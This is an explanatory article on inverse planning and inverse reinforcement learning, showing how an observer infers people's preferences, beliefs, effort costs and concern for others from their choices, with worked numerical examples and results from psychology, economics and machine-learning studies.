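# Inverse planning: inferring what people value, and how much they care about others, from what they do

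## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Inverse planning is a way of working out what people want and believe from what they do. The observer assumes that people pursue what they value more or less sensibly, and reasons backwards from their actions to their values. People do this informally all the time. Since the 1970s, economists, computer scientists and psychologists have developed mathematical versions of it to forecast behaviour, teach machines what people want, and explain how people understand one another.

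*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks serve his campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. From his office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

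Sixteen people watched animations of paths like this and rated what the student liked and what he had believed when he set out. They judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. Because the Mexican truck is not in the scene, an observer who considered only which truck he walked towards or ended up at would not have inferred that he liked Mexican food best.

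### The parts of the inference

To reach the same answer by calculation, the observer has to assign a value to the student's meal from each truck and subtract a little for each step he walks. Together these make up his reward function, written r, which gives each situation and action a number for how much he values it. The steps matter because walking past a good lunch makes sense only if he hoped for one that was enough better to make up for the walk.

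The student cannot see whether the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, so what he hoped for depends on his beliefs, meaning the probability he gives each possibility. His actions reflect both his desires and his beliefs. Someone who mildly prefers Mexican food and feels sure the truck is there may take the same walk as someone who loves it but thinks the truck is unlikely to be there. His return trip helps to separate desire from belief, because he chose to walk all the way back after seeing the Lebanese truck up close.

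The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads to each next state, the rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball; an action is a choice of club and shot; the transition probabilities capture the uncertainty about where the ball will land; and each shot has a reward of −1. Modelling the student's lunch requires a slightly richer version, a partially observable MDP, because a wall hides part of the state from him and he has to act on his beliefs.

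In an MDP the value of an action includes what it leads to. Writing s for the current state, a for the action and γ for the discount factor, the value is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, V(s′) is the value of carrying on as well as possible from there, and the sum runs over all the states that might come next. A step past the Korean truck has a negative reward of its own. It can still have the highest Q of any step available, because of what may be parked around the corner.

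People do not always take the action with the highest Q, and the usual allowance for this is the softmax choice rule:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

An agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very large values the agent almost never picks the worse option. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, someone with β = 1 picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and someone with β = 2.5 about 92 per cent. (β = 2.5 best matched people's judgements of the student's wants and beliefs.) Without an allowance for worse choices, a single stray step would rule out an otherwise excellent explanation.

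The MDP and the choice rule together form a planning model, which runs from values and beliefs to actions. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(values, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, beliefs) × P(values, beliefs)

The last term is the prior, the observer's opinion before the student moves. The middle term comes from the planning model and is the probability that a person with those values and beliefs would walk that path. The result is the posterior, a set of probabilities over possible values and beliefs. With three trucks and two spots, a computer can calculate it by trying a grid of combinations.

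Baker and colleagues tested whether their model needed all its parts by removing some of them. Across 73 different paths, the full model's estimates of desire correlated at 0.91 with people's ratings, and its estimates of belief at 0.78. When they removed the penalty for walking, the correlations fell to 0.75 for desire and 0.10 for belief. When they assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desire and roughly zero for belief. A rule of thumb based only on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the data, did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62.

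These results have two limitations. The researchers generated 78 paths but excluded five that did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. The correlations also measure agreement with human observers. The student is a triangle on a screen with no actual food preferences, so the experiment can show that people reason in roughly this way, but not that this reasoning identifies anyone's values correctly.

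### Copying a person and inferring what they want

If the trucks always parked in the same places, we could predict the student's lunch without knowing his values, by recording what he does in each situation and predicting that he will do the same again. Such a record is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Machine-learning researchers call learning a policy from examples imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and what economists call reduced-form models are closely related. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that copying has the advantage of not requiring the assumption that the person chooses well.

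Even a method that estimates a reward function may not need to find the right one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert it learned from, judged by the expert's own reward function, even though it might never recover that function. Knowing the expert's true values therefore seems almost unnecessary for someone who wants a machine to do the same job in the same place.

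A record of the student's past walks is less useful for predicting his route when his surroundings change. Suppose builders put a fence across his usual route. The record doesn't show how he walks when the fence is there, but an observer who has estimated what he likes can add the fence to the MDP, solve it again and predict a new route.

Infants appear to do something similar. In experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues, babies watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. The babies looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Babies who had watched the same jump with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both. The first group seems to have attributed a goal to the circle and expected its movement to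 change with the circumstances.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, wrote that expectation as a formula. To predict a path in a new environment, the observer works out the likely path under each possible goal and averages the results, giving each goal the posterior probability it earned in the old environment:

P(new path | old path) = Σ P(new path | goal, new environment) × P(goal | old path)

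They argued that policies learned in one environment give no such guidance when the environment's structure changes, and that learning them takes many more observations.

A simulated robot shows the same contrast. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a four-legged "ant". After training the ant, the researchers disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by imitation failed completely. With a reward function that the researchers had designed to carry over to new conditions, the ant could develop a new crawling gait.

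An inferred reward function carries over to new situations only if it separates what the agent wants from the circumstances in which the agent was observed. This is hard because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well.

### How three fields came to the problem

Economists arrived at the softmax rule first, through work on commuter trains. In 1970 transport planners forecast travel with "gravity models", which divided a city into zones and assumed that traffic between two zones rose with their size and fell with the travel time between them. These models were of little use for forecasting travel on a kind of transport that did not yet exist. Daniel McFadden, an economist then at Berkeley, proposed modelling the choices of individual travellers instead. People facing the same options will choose differently because their tastes differ. An observer who cannot see those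 tastes can still calculate the probability of each choice from the costs and features of the options. The resulting formula, which economists call multinomial logit, is the softmax rule.

While San Francisco was building a new rail system, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), McFadden set out to forecast its use. He later described the work in ACCESS Magazine (2002). The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of journeys to work. His team forecast 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

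McFadden himself warned against making too much of this result. His team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, forecasting a bus share of 14.9 per cent when the actual figure was 12.2. They also underestimated how many would drive alone, forecasting 55.8 per cent against an actual 59.9. These are still respectable forecasts for a transport system that nobody in the sample had yet used, but the near-perfect BART figure was partly luck.

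McFadden's travellers made one choice at a time. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended the approach to choices that unfold over years. He studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, repeatedly decided whether to replace an engine or keep it running. Rust admitted that "few people are likely to take particular interest in Harold Zurcher", but he wanted a simple case to demonstrate his method. The method searches for the preferences that best explain a person's choices, solving the person's long-run decision problem for each set of preferences it tries. Economists call this approach dynamic discrete choice.

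Computer scientists came to this question through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that somebody has to write down. The reward is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but much harder for wiping a table or scrambling an egg. Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They thought it could be used to teach machines skilled behaviour from examples and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

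Researchers have since applied the method on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust single out a 2024 Google Maps project that used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Psychologists wanted to explain how observers make sense of other people's behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people do this by assuming that others pursue their desires efficiently, given their beliefs. In 2009, Baker and colleagues turned this idea into a computational model, which they called inverse planning by analogy with the older description of vision as "inverse graphics". They showed adults animations of "aliens" moving through mazes and asked which of three marked goals each alien was heading for. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one of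 the goals. When an alien ignored the gap and went around the wall, people took the unused short cut into account and rated that goal as less likely.

Researchers in the three fields now use much the same mathematics, but they explain the randomness in it differently. In the economists' version, Zurcher always picks the option that is best for him, and his choices look random because he knows things about each engine that the economist does not. Rawat and Rust show that if those unseen factors follow one particular distribution, his choices follow the softmax rule exactly, with β equal to one divided by the spread of the unseen factors. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that the agent prefers to vary its behaviour. Psychologists mostly treat the randomness as imperfect planning.

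Both explanations give the same formula for the choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell from the choices alone which is true. The difference still matters, because a detour by the student is either a mistake, which the observer should discount, or a sign of some reason the observer has missed.

### Which values?

The word "values" covers at least three things: what a person's choices maximise, what is good for that person, and what that person thinks is right. These often differ. The student's choices imply that he ranks Mexican food highest. His doctor may think he would be better off with the Lebanese salad. He may believe that eating meat is wrong and still order the pork.

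Inverse planning tries to infer what a person's choices maximise. The reward function is the rule under which their behaviour is close to the best available, and they need not be conscious of it. McFadden took a similar view of travellers, suggesting in ACCESS Magazine that forecasts based on simple self-interest are often about right because people pick up habits that keep them from straying too far from it, whether or not they consciously work out what is best.

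He also gave an example of how choices and interests diverge. Drivers respond more strongly to a parking charge than to the depreciation of their car, although both cost them money. An observer who inferred values directly from their behaviour would conclude that they care less about a dollar lost to depreciation than a dollar spent on parking. That conclusion may well predict how much they drive, but it is hard to take seriously as an account of what is good for them.

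Economists fairly often draw conclusions about people's welfare from their choices, usually on purpose. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences of Danish car owners, who have long paid one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would improve the welfare of most Danes. This conclusion requires the extra assumption that people generally choose what is good for them. That may be reasonable for cars, but the assumption does not come from the behaviour, and someone studying gambling or cigarettes would want to think hard before making it.

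Moral convictions enter the reward function only to the extent that people act on them. If the student avoids the Korean truck because he objects to how its owner treats the staff, his path looks the same as if he disliked kimchi. An observer would need to see him in other situations to tell which reason he had.

An observer might try to learn both what he wants and how much he cares about other people. Suppose he has walked to the far truck to buy lunch for a colleague who loves Lebanese food. His reward function needs a term for her lunch, multiplied by a welfare weight, which is a number for how much he values her welfare relative to his own. An observer who leaves that term out will conclude that he likes Lebanese food himself.

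## Working out one person's preferences from their choices

A woman walks past the café next to her office and buys her coffee at another one further on. The longer walk costs her 1 unit more effort. An observer can work out how much better she finds the far café's coffee in six steps:

1. List the candidate values. Suppose the far café's coffee is worth 0, 1 or 3 units more to her than the near café's.
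2. List the options she had. Both cafés were open, and she was going to buy a coffee at one of them.
3. Choose a planning model. Here it is the softmax choice rule with β = 1.
4. Compute how likely each candidate makes her choice. After subtracting the cost of the walk, the far café leads by −1, 0 or 2 units. With two options the softmax rule becomes P(far) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead)), which gives 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88.
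5. Multiply each result by the candidate's prior probability. An observer with no opinion beforehand gives each candidate one third, so the products are 0.09, 0.17 and 0.29.
6. Normalise, which means dividing each product by their total (0.55) so that the results add up to 1. The posterior probabilities are 0.16, 0.30 and 0.53.

The same walk can be worth much more or much less as evidence, depending on the circumstances:

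| Extra value of the far café | Before any walk | One walk, β = 1 | One walk, β = 0.1 | One walk, near café closed | Five walks, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

With β = 0.1 she chooses almost at random and would often end up at the far café anyway, so the observer learns little from the walk. If the near café was closed, she had only one place to go, so every candidate gives her choice a probability of 1 and the observer learns nothing. If she could also have gone without coffee, that counts as an option, and the walk is evidence again. Five walks in a row leave the observer nearly certain of her preference, provided that each morning's choice is independent of the others.

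One might expect a perfectly reliable chooser to be the easiest person to learn from. But if she never makes a worse choice, her choices reveal only the order of her preferences, not their strength. Whether the far café leads by 1 unit or by 10, she goes there every day. Under the softmax rule, how often she goes also depends on the size of the lead:

log [P(far) / P(near)] = β × lead

If she goes to the far café on 88 per cent of mornings and β = 1, the lead is about 2. A lead of 4 with β = 0.5 would produce the same 88 per cent, so the observer needs other evidence to estimate β, such as how her choices change when the walk gets longer.

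The inference also depends on how the options are listed. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, discuss an old example of McFadden's. A commuter can drive or take a red bus, and likes both equally. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for the paint. This should not change how often the commuter drives, but the softmax rule cuts the probability of driving from one half to one third. An observer who relies on the rule and sees the commuter drive will infer a stronger liking for driving than if there were only the red bus.

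The calculation also can't return an explanation that isn't on the list. If the woman goes to the far café because her sister works there, the observer will still infer some value for the coffee from her choice. The planning model may be wrong about her in other ways too. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people often hold false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time.

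### From one choice to a whole route

Most behaviour consists of many small choices. If the observer sees a series of actions, the planning model gives a probability for each one, and the observer multiplies them together:

P(r | path) ∝ P(r) × P(a₁ | s₁, r) × P(a₂ | s₂, r) × …

Each of these probabilities depends on Q, the value of an action including everything it leads to. Computing Q requires an assumption about how the person will choose later on. One possibility is to assume that she will make the best choice at every later step, even though she is choosing imperfectly now. The alternative is to apply the softmax rule to her future choices as well, using what Rawat and Rust call the soft Bellman equation. Written with this β, it has two parts:

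Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The first line is the same as before. In the second, the sum runs over all the actions open to her in state s, and the result is a smoothed maximum. If β is large, V(s) is very close to the value of her best action. If β = 1 and she has two actions worth 2 units each, V(s) is 2.69, because the formula gives two good options a slightly higher value than one. To solve the equations, a computer starts from any guess at V, uses it to calculate Q, uses Q to calculate a new V, and repeats until the numbers stop changing. This always converges if the discount factor γ is below 1, although slowly if γ is close to 1.

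A small change to the café example shows the difference between the two assumptions. Suppose the far café is on a square, next to a third café whose coffee is no better than the near one's. The woman now chooses first whether to walk on to the square, which lowers her reward by 1, and then, if she does, which café to enter. Suppose also that the far café's coffee gives her 1 more unit of reward than the near one's, that β = 1 and that she does not discount future rewards. Trips to the near and far cafés then have the same total reward, zero.

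If she expects to choose perfectly once she reaches the square, the square is worth 1, and walking on is as good as stopping. She walks on with probability 0.50 and then enters the far café with probability 0.73, so she makes the whole trip with probability 0.37. She goes to the near café with probability 0.50, although that trip is no better. Rawat and Rust call it "label bias" when a route with fewer branches gets a higher probability than an equally good route with more. With the soft equation, the square is worth 1.31, she walks on with probability 0.58, and both trips have a probability of 0.42. When the outcome of every action is certain and there is no discounting, the soft equation always makes a route's probability proportional to exp(β × total reward).

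This is tidier, but the third café now makes her more likely to walk on, even though it sells nothing she can't get next to her office. This is the blue bus problem again. The increase makes sense only if the third café would suit her best on some mornings.

### Ways to compute the answer

With three candidates, the observer can try them all. Jern and colleagues do the same for a choice among three sweets, A, B and X. Each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 units to the chooser, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so there are eight combinations of values to check. When the chooser takes X, the probability that X is worth 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.56. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten sweets with ten possible values each would make ten billion.

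Random sampling avoids having to list every possible set of values. Jern's textbook chapter *Social cognition* works through an example with fruit. Rue chooses a peach, an apple and an orange together over a banana. Jules chooses a peach over an apple, an orange and a banana together. The computer repeats two steps 2,000 times: it draws a set of values for the four fruits from the prior, then calculates the probability of each person's choice under those values. On average, Rue's choice has a probability of 0.97 and Jules's a probability of 0.03. These averages are the totals needed for the normalising step. Almost anyone would choose as Rue did, so her choice reveals little about how much she likes peaches. Jules's choice is very unlikely unless she likes peaches a great deal. If a peach is worth 4 units to her and every other fruit 1, the probability of her choice is 0.73.

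Drawing from the prior is wasteful when there is a lot of behaviour to explain, because hardly any of the draws will fit it. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which searches more selectively using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The computer starts from some reward function, makes a small random change, solves the MDP again and compares how well the old and new versions explain the behaviour, taking the prior into account. It always keeps a change that improves the explanation, and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse. In the long run it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The drawback is that it must solve the MDP again at nearly every step. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the expert's future choices would be perfect, so their method suffers from label bias.

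Economists more often look for the single set of preferences that makes the observed choices most probable. Rust's method for the bus engines does this by solving the soft Bellman equation for every set of preferences it tries. The usual way of solving it takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided most of this work by first estimating how often people take each action in each state, then using those frequencies instead of solving the equation again for every set of preferences. However, any error in the frequencies carries over into the estimated preferences.

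Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the softmax rule from a different starting point. Suppose the observer describes each trip by a few features, such as its length or whether it ends at the far café, and counts how often each feature occurs. Many policies would produce the same counts. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most unpredictable of these, the one with the greatest entropy, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond what the data require. That policy follows the softmax rule, with a reward function that gives each feature a weight. To find the weights, the computer solves the soft Bellman equation, calculates how often each feature would occur under the resulting policy, and raises the weight of any feature that occurs less often than in the data.

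In the café example, suppose the woman goes to the far café on seven mornings out of ten. If the observer starts by assuming that its coffee is worth 1 unit extra, the softmax rule predicts only five mornings. The observer therefore raises the value, and at 1.85 the rule predicts seven. This value also makes the ten observed choices most probable. Rawat and Rust show that, in general, the maximum entropy method and the economists' maximum likelihood method adjust their estimates by the same amount and reach the same final estimates.

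Both methods need a fair amount of data. After a single walk, to the far café, the extra value that makes the observed choice most probable is infinite, and so is the one that matches the observed frequency of one visit out of one. Bayesian inference gives a probability of 0.53 that the extra value is 3, which is a much more sensible conclusion. With hundreds of trips, the prior matters less and the faster methods have the advantage. None of the methods can detect some changes to a reward function, known as potential shaping, because they leave behaviour unchanged.

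### Why different assumptions lead to the same formula

Economists attribute the randomness in the woman's choices to reasons the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers often attribute it to a liking for variety. There is a reason both explanations lead to the softmax rule.

Take the machine-learning version first. Let π(a) be the probability that she takes action a. The entropy of her policy is H(π) = −Σ π(a) × log π(a), which is zero if she always does the same thing and largest if all her options are equally likely. If she gets a bonus for entropy, she chooses the probabilities that maximise

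Σ π(a) × Q(s, a) + (1/β) × H(π)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains her nothing. Q(s, a) − (1/β) × log π(a) must therefore be the same for every action, which gives the softmax rule, π(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

In the economists' version, each option has a hidden reward on top of Q, drawn afresh each time from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. She takes an option she rarely chooses only when its hidden reward is unusually large. When she takes action a, its hidden reward is on average −(1/β) × log π(a). Averaged over all her choices, this equals (1/β) × H(π), the bonus in the other version. With two equally good cafés and β = 1, she gains 0.69 units in both versions. The gain comes from picking the café that happens to suit her that day in the economists' version, and from being unpredictable in the other.

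Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula without assuming anything about what the person enjoys, because in their derivation the entropy describes the observer's caution. Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the formula also follows if people have to spend effort to find out which option is best, although they considered only one choice at a time.

The economists Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, and their doubt seems reasonable for coffee. The interpretation matters when someone wants to use the result to help her. If hidden reasons drive her choices, she loses 0.69 units of real enjoyment when one of two equally good cafés closes, but if her choices vary because she isn't paying attention, she may lose nothing.

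### What counts as success

A researcher can check an inferred reward function against the values programmed into a simulated agent, against a person's later choices, or against the judgments of human observers. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward function, lets an artificial agent act on it, and checks whether the method recovers that function. This is the only check in which the researcher knows the right answer. It is also easier than inferring real people's preferences, because the researcher usually gives the agent the same planning model that the observer assumes. Suppose a simulated woman values the far café at 3 units extra and has β = 1, so she goes there 88 per cent of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 2 will conclude that the extra value is 2 instead of 3.

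That observer will still predict her choices perfectly as long as nothing changes. But if the far café moves, so that the extra walk subtracts 3 units instead of 1 from the value of going there, she will go there half the time, while the observer will expect her to go only 12 per cent of the time. Predicting new choices is therefore a much harder test when the circumstances are new as well.

Researchers have tested such predictions in both familiar and new conditions. Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and their predictions matched nearly 80 per cent of the driving in data they had set aside. Those data covered the same drivers, city and roads as the data used for learning. McFadden's forecast for a railway that had not yet opened was a stricter test, as was a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, which Rawat and Rust cite. Todd and Wolpin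 used only the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

Psychologists usually compare a model's output with what human observers conclude from the same behaviour. As with the food trucks, the observers can be wrong even when the match is close. Discussing their 2009 maze experiments, Baker and colleagues compare people's understanding of others with their intuitions about moving objects, which are simpler than the real physics. People may likewise use a simplified model of other people.

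### Judging aliens in mazes

In the first of those experiments, 16 people watched 99 clips of aliens moving around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Each clip stopped partway, and they rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three goals, marked A, B and C. In the model, each step carried a penalty, so an efficient alien would take the shortest path.

The researchers compared several ideas about what sort of goal an alien might have. In the simplest model it has one fixed goal, and any detour is a mistake. In a second model it occasionally changes its mind. In a third it may have an errand to run at some unmarked place on the way. They also tested a rule of thumb with no planning in it at all, which assumes that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. The numbers below are correlations with people's answers:

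| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Errand on the way | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal as the alien moves | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge afterwards what the goal had been | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a path from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

On the first task the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best planning model, because in most clips an alien moving towards a goal is also taking the shortest path to it. The difference came from clips where the alien went around a wall instead of taking the short cut to B, and then made a move that suited A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the rule of thumb uses only the last move and rated them about equal. If the alien then turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

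For the second task, another 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. Their answers varied with the point they were asked about, whereas a model with one unchanging goal has to give the same answer for every point on the path.

Only the third task involved prediction. Twenty-three people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from somewhere new. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, they expected it to do so again, and more strongly when the detour was long or the journeys began in different places. The errand model reproduces this pattern. It can explain any deviation in a path by adding an errand, so the researchers gave errands a lower prior probability to keep the model from inferring one from a single small deviation.

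No single model matched people's ratings best in all three tasks, which is a weakness. The best value of β also varied, from 2 on the first task to 0.5 on the second and 5 on the third. A researcher who can choose the type of goal and the value of β for each experiment has a lot of freedom to fit the answers. Baker and colleagues partly answered this objection. They tested each model on data they had not used to fit it. They also calculated, without using people's ratings, which model best explained the aliens' movements, and in all three experiments that model also matched the ratings best. People may have worked out from the clips what kind of goals the aliens had.

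### Sweets and electric shocks

Unlike goals in a maze, preferences come in degrees. To test how people infer them, Jern and colleagues printed 47 choices on cards and gave them to 85 students. For about half the students, each card showed the bags of sweets on offer and the one somebody had taken, which always contained a sweet called X. The students ranked the cards from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the person liked X. The weakest cards showed only one bag, so the person had no alternative, as with the closed café. On the strongest card, the person had taken a bag containing only X and left a bag of four other sweets.

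The researchers used the softmax rule and Bayes' rule to predict the order, without fitting anything to the students' answers. The predicted order's rank correlation with the students' average order was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The other students judged choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. For this group, the correlation was 0.90.

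The researchers also tested versions that left out parts of the calculation. One considered only how likely a choice would be for somebody who liked X best, and ignored how likely it would be for anybody else. Its correlation with the students' order was −0.51 for sweets and −0.28 for shocks, because it treats taking the only bag on offer as excellent evidence of liking X best. Another version considered only how surprising the choice was overall, and its correlations were 0.74 and 0.59. People seem to do something very like normalising when they compare different choices, although it can look like a formality when there is only one choice to explain.

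An older theory in psychology holds that people use a set of clues, such as how many other things were in the chosen bag and how many things the person gave up. Jern and colleagues wrote down ten such clues and fitted weights to them. On cards held back from the fitting, the clues reached an average correlation of 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. A better fitting method, which favours fewer clues and smaller weights, raised these to 0.85 and 0.88. For shocks that is practically as good as the Bayesian model, and a single clue beat the model for 21 of the 39 students whose answers the researchers analysed. So the evidence that people invert a planning model is strong for things they want and mixed for things they want to avoid.

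Clues can also conflict. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson showed people two choices like these. Lee takes X and A, leaving two other pairs. Rachel takes X alone, leaving two other single items. Lee gave up more, which suggests that he likes X more, but he may have wanted A. Newtson's principles did not determine which clue should count for more. The Bayesian model slightly favours Rachel as the one who likes X more, because Lee could like X as much as possible and still prefer one of the other pairs. Jern and colleagues repeated this comparison, along with seven others, with 160 people online. Those who saw Lee's and Rachel's choices also favoured Rachel, and the model predicted the direction of the answer in all eight comparisons.

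A model in which people always choose perfectly would have done just as well up to this point. A last experiment, with 30 people, distinguished the two models. Some of its comparisons were between a single choice and the same choice made several times. A perfect chooser would do the same thing every time, so the repeats should add no evidence. Participants nevertheless treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, just as five walks to the far café are better evidence than one.

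Children make these inferences too. Preschoolers who see someone repeatedly pick a rare kind of toy out of a box conclude that the person likes that kind, since random picks would mostly have been the common kind. Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that the economists' choice model could account for the results of three earlier papers on children, and that a fourth supported its predictions.

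### Costs as well as rewards

So far the observer has known what the walk costs. In real life people differ in this as much as in their taste in coffee. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, proposed that people understand each other from an early age as weighing rewards against costs, and the theory takes its name from that paper. The utility of a plan is the reward from its outcome minus the cost of carrying it out:

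U(outcome, plan) = R(outcome) − C(plan)

The observer must infer R and C together. Jern illustrates the problem with two people who both take a peach instead of a banana. One has both fruits in front of her, while the other has the peach in front of her and the banana on a high shelf in another room. The second person may like peaches just as much, but her choice is weaker evidence that she does, because the peach was also easier to get.

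As Jern recounts in *Social cognition*, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with agents moving around a seven-by-seven grid. Participants saw an agent's path and rated the costs and rewards the agent seemed to attach to different places. The researchers' model started with all costs and rewards equally likely, used the softmax rule for each step and applied Bayes' rule to the whole path. It fitted people's ratings better than simpler models did. An earlier paper, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, had found the same advantage over a model that infers only goals.

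Suppose the observer in the café example doesn't know the cost of the longer walk, which is either 0 or 2 units with equal probability, and β is still 1. After the woman walks to the far café, the probability that its coffee is worth 3 units extra is 0.51, slightly less than when the observer knew the cost was 1. But the observer also learns about the cost, because the probability that it is 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

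Her other walks can help explain this one. If she also takes the long way home through the park, where there is no coffee, she probably enjoys walking, so her trip to the far café is weaker evidence that she prefers its coffee. Once the observer is sure that the walk doesn't reduce the trip's value to her, the probability that the coffee is worth 3 units extra falls to 0.44. If instead she takes the lift to the first floor every morning and complains about her knees, and the observer becomes sure that the walk reduces the trip's value to her by 2 units, the probability rises to 0.65.

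## Adding a weight on another person's welfare

People also bear costs when somebody else gets the reward. Ana spends a Saturday helping Ben move house, and an observer who considers only what she gets out of it will struggle to explain why. The simplest solution is to add one term to her utility:

U = own payoff + λ × other's payoff

Here λ is the welfare weight, the largest amount of her own welfare that Ana would give up to raise Ben's by one unit. Psychologists usually call it the welfare tradeoff ratio, as Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) do in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*. In machine learning, *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls its version an altruism level and tries to separate it from what each agent wants for itself.

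If λ is 0, Ana doesn't care what happens to Ben and will give up nothing to help or harm him. If λ is 0.5, a unit for Ben is worth half a unit to her, so she will give up 4 units if he gains more than 8. If λ is 1, she values his welfare as much as her own and chooses whatever makes the total largest. If λ is above 1, she is willing to give up more than he gains. If λ is negative, she benefits from his losses. At −0.5, for example, she would give up as many as 4 units to make him lose 8.

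Qi and colleagues define λ as a summary of everything that makes Ana willing to help or harm Ben, including concern for her reputation, so a positive λ doesn't have to mean affection.

### Two decisions by Ana

Suppose an observer thinks that λ is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1, and that β = 0.5. Ana gives up 4 units so that Ben gains 8. Giving changes her utility by −4 + 8λ, which is −4, 0 or 4. Under the softmax rule, she would give with probability 0.12, 0.50 or 0.88, respectively. The observer multiplies these by the prior and normalises to get posterior probabilities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59 for the three values of λ.

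The next day Ana could give up 6 units for the same gain to Ben, and she refuses. Giving would have changed her utility by −6, −2 or 2, so the probabilities of refusing are 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. The observer multiplies these by the first day's posterior and normalises again:

| Welfare weight λ | Before | After she gives up 4 | After she refuses to give up 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
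| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Each choice sets a threshold for λ, equal to Ana's loss divided by Ben's gain. The threshold was 4/8 = 0.5 on the first day and 6/8 = 0.75 on the second. If Ana always chose the option she valued more, her λ would have to lie between 0.5 and 0.75. Because she sometimes doesn't, the observer still gives λ = 1 a probability of one third.

Doing a favour that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of concern. If Ana had given up only 1 unit for Ben's 8, the threshold would have been 0.125 and the posterior 0.17, 0.38 and 0.45. Refusing such a favour is much more informative. If she had kept that 1 unit, the probability that she doesn't care about Ben at all would have risen from 0.33 to 0.75.

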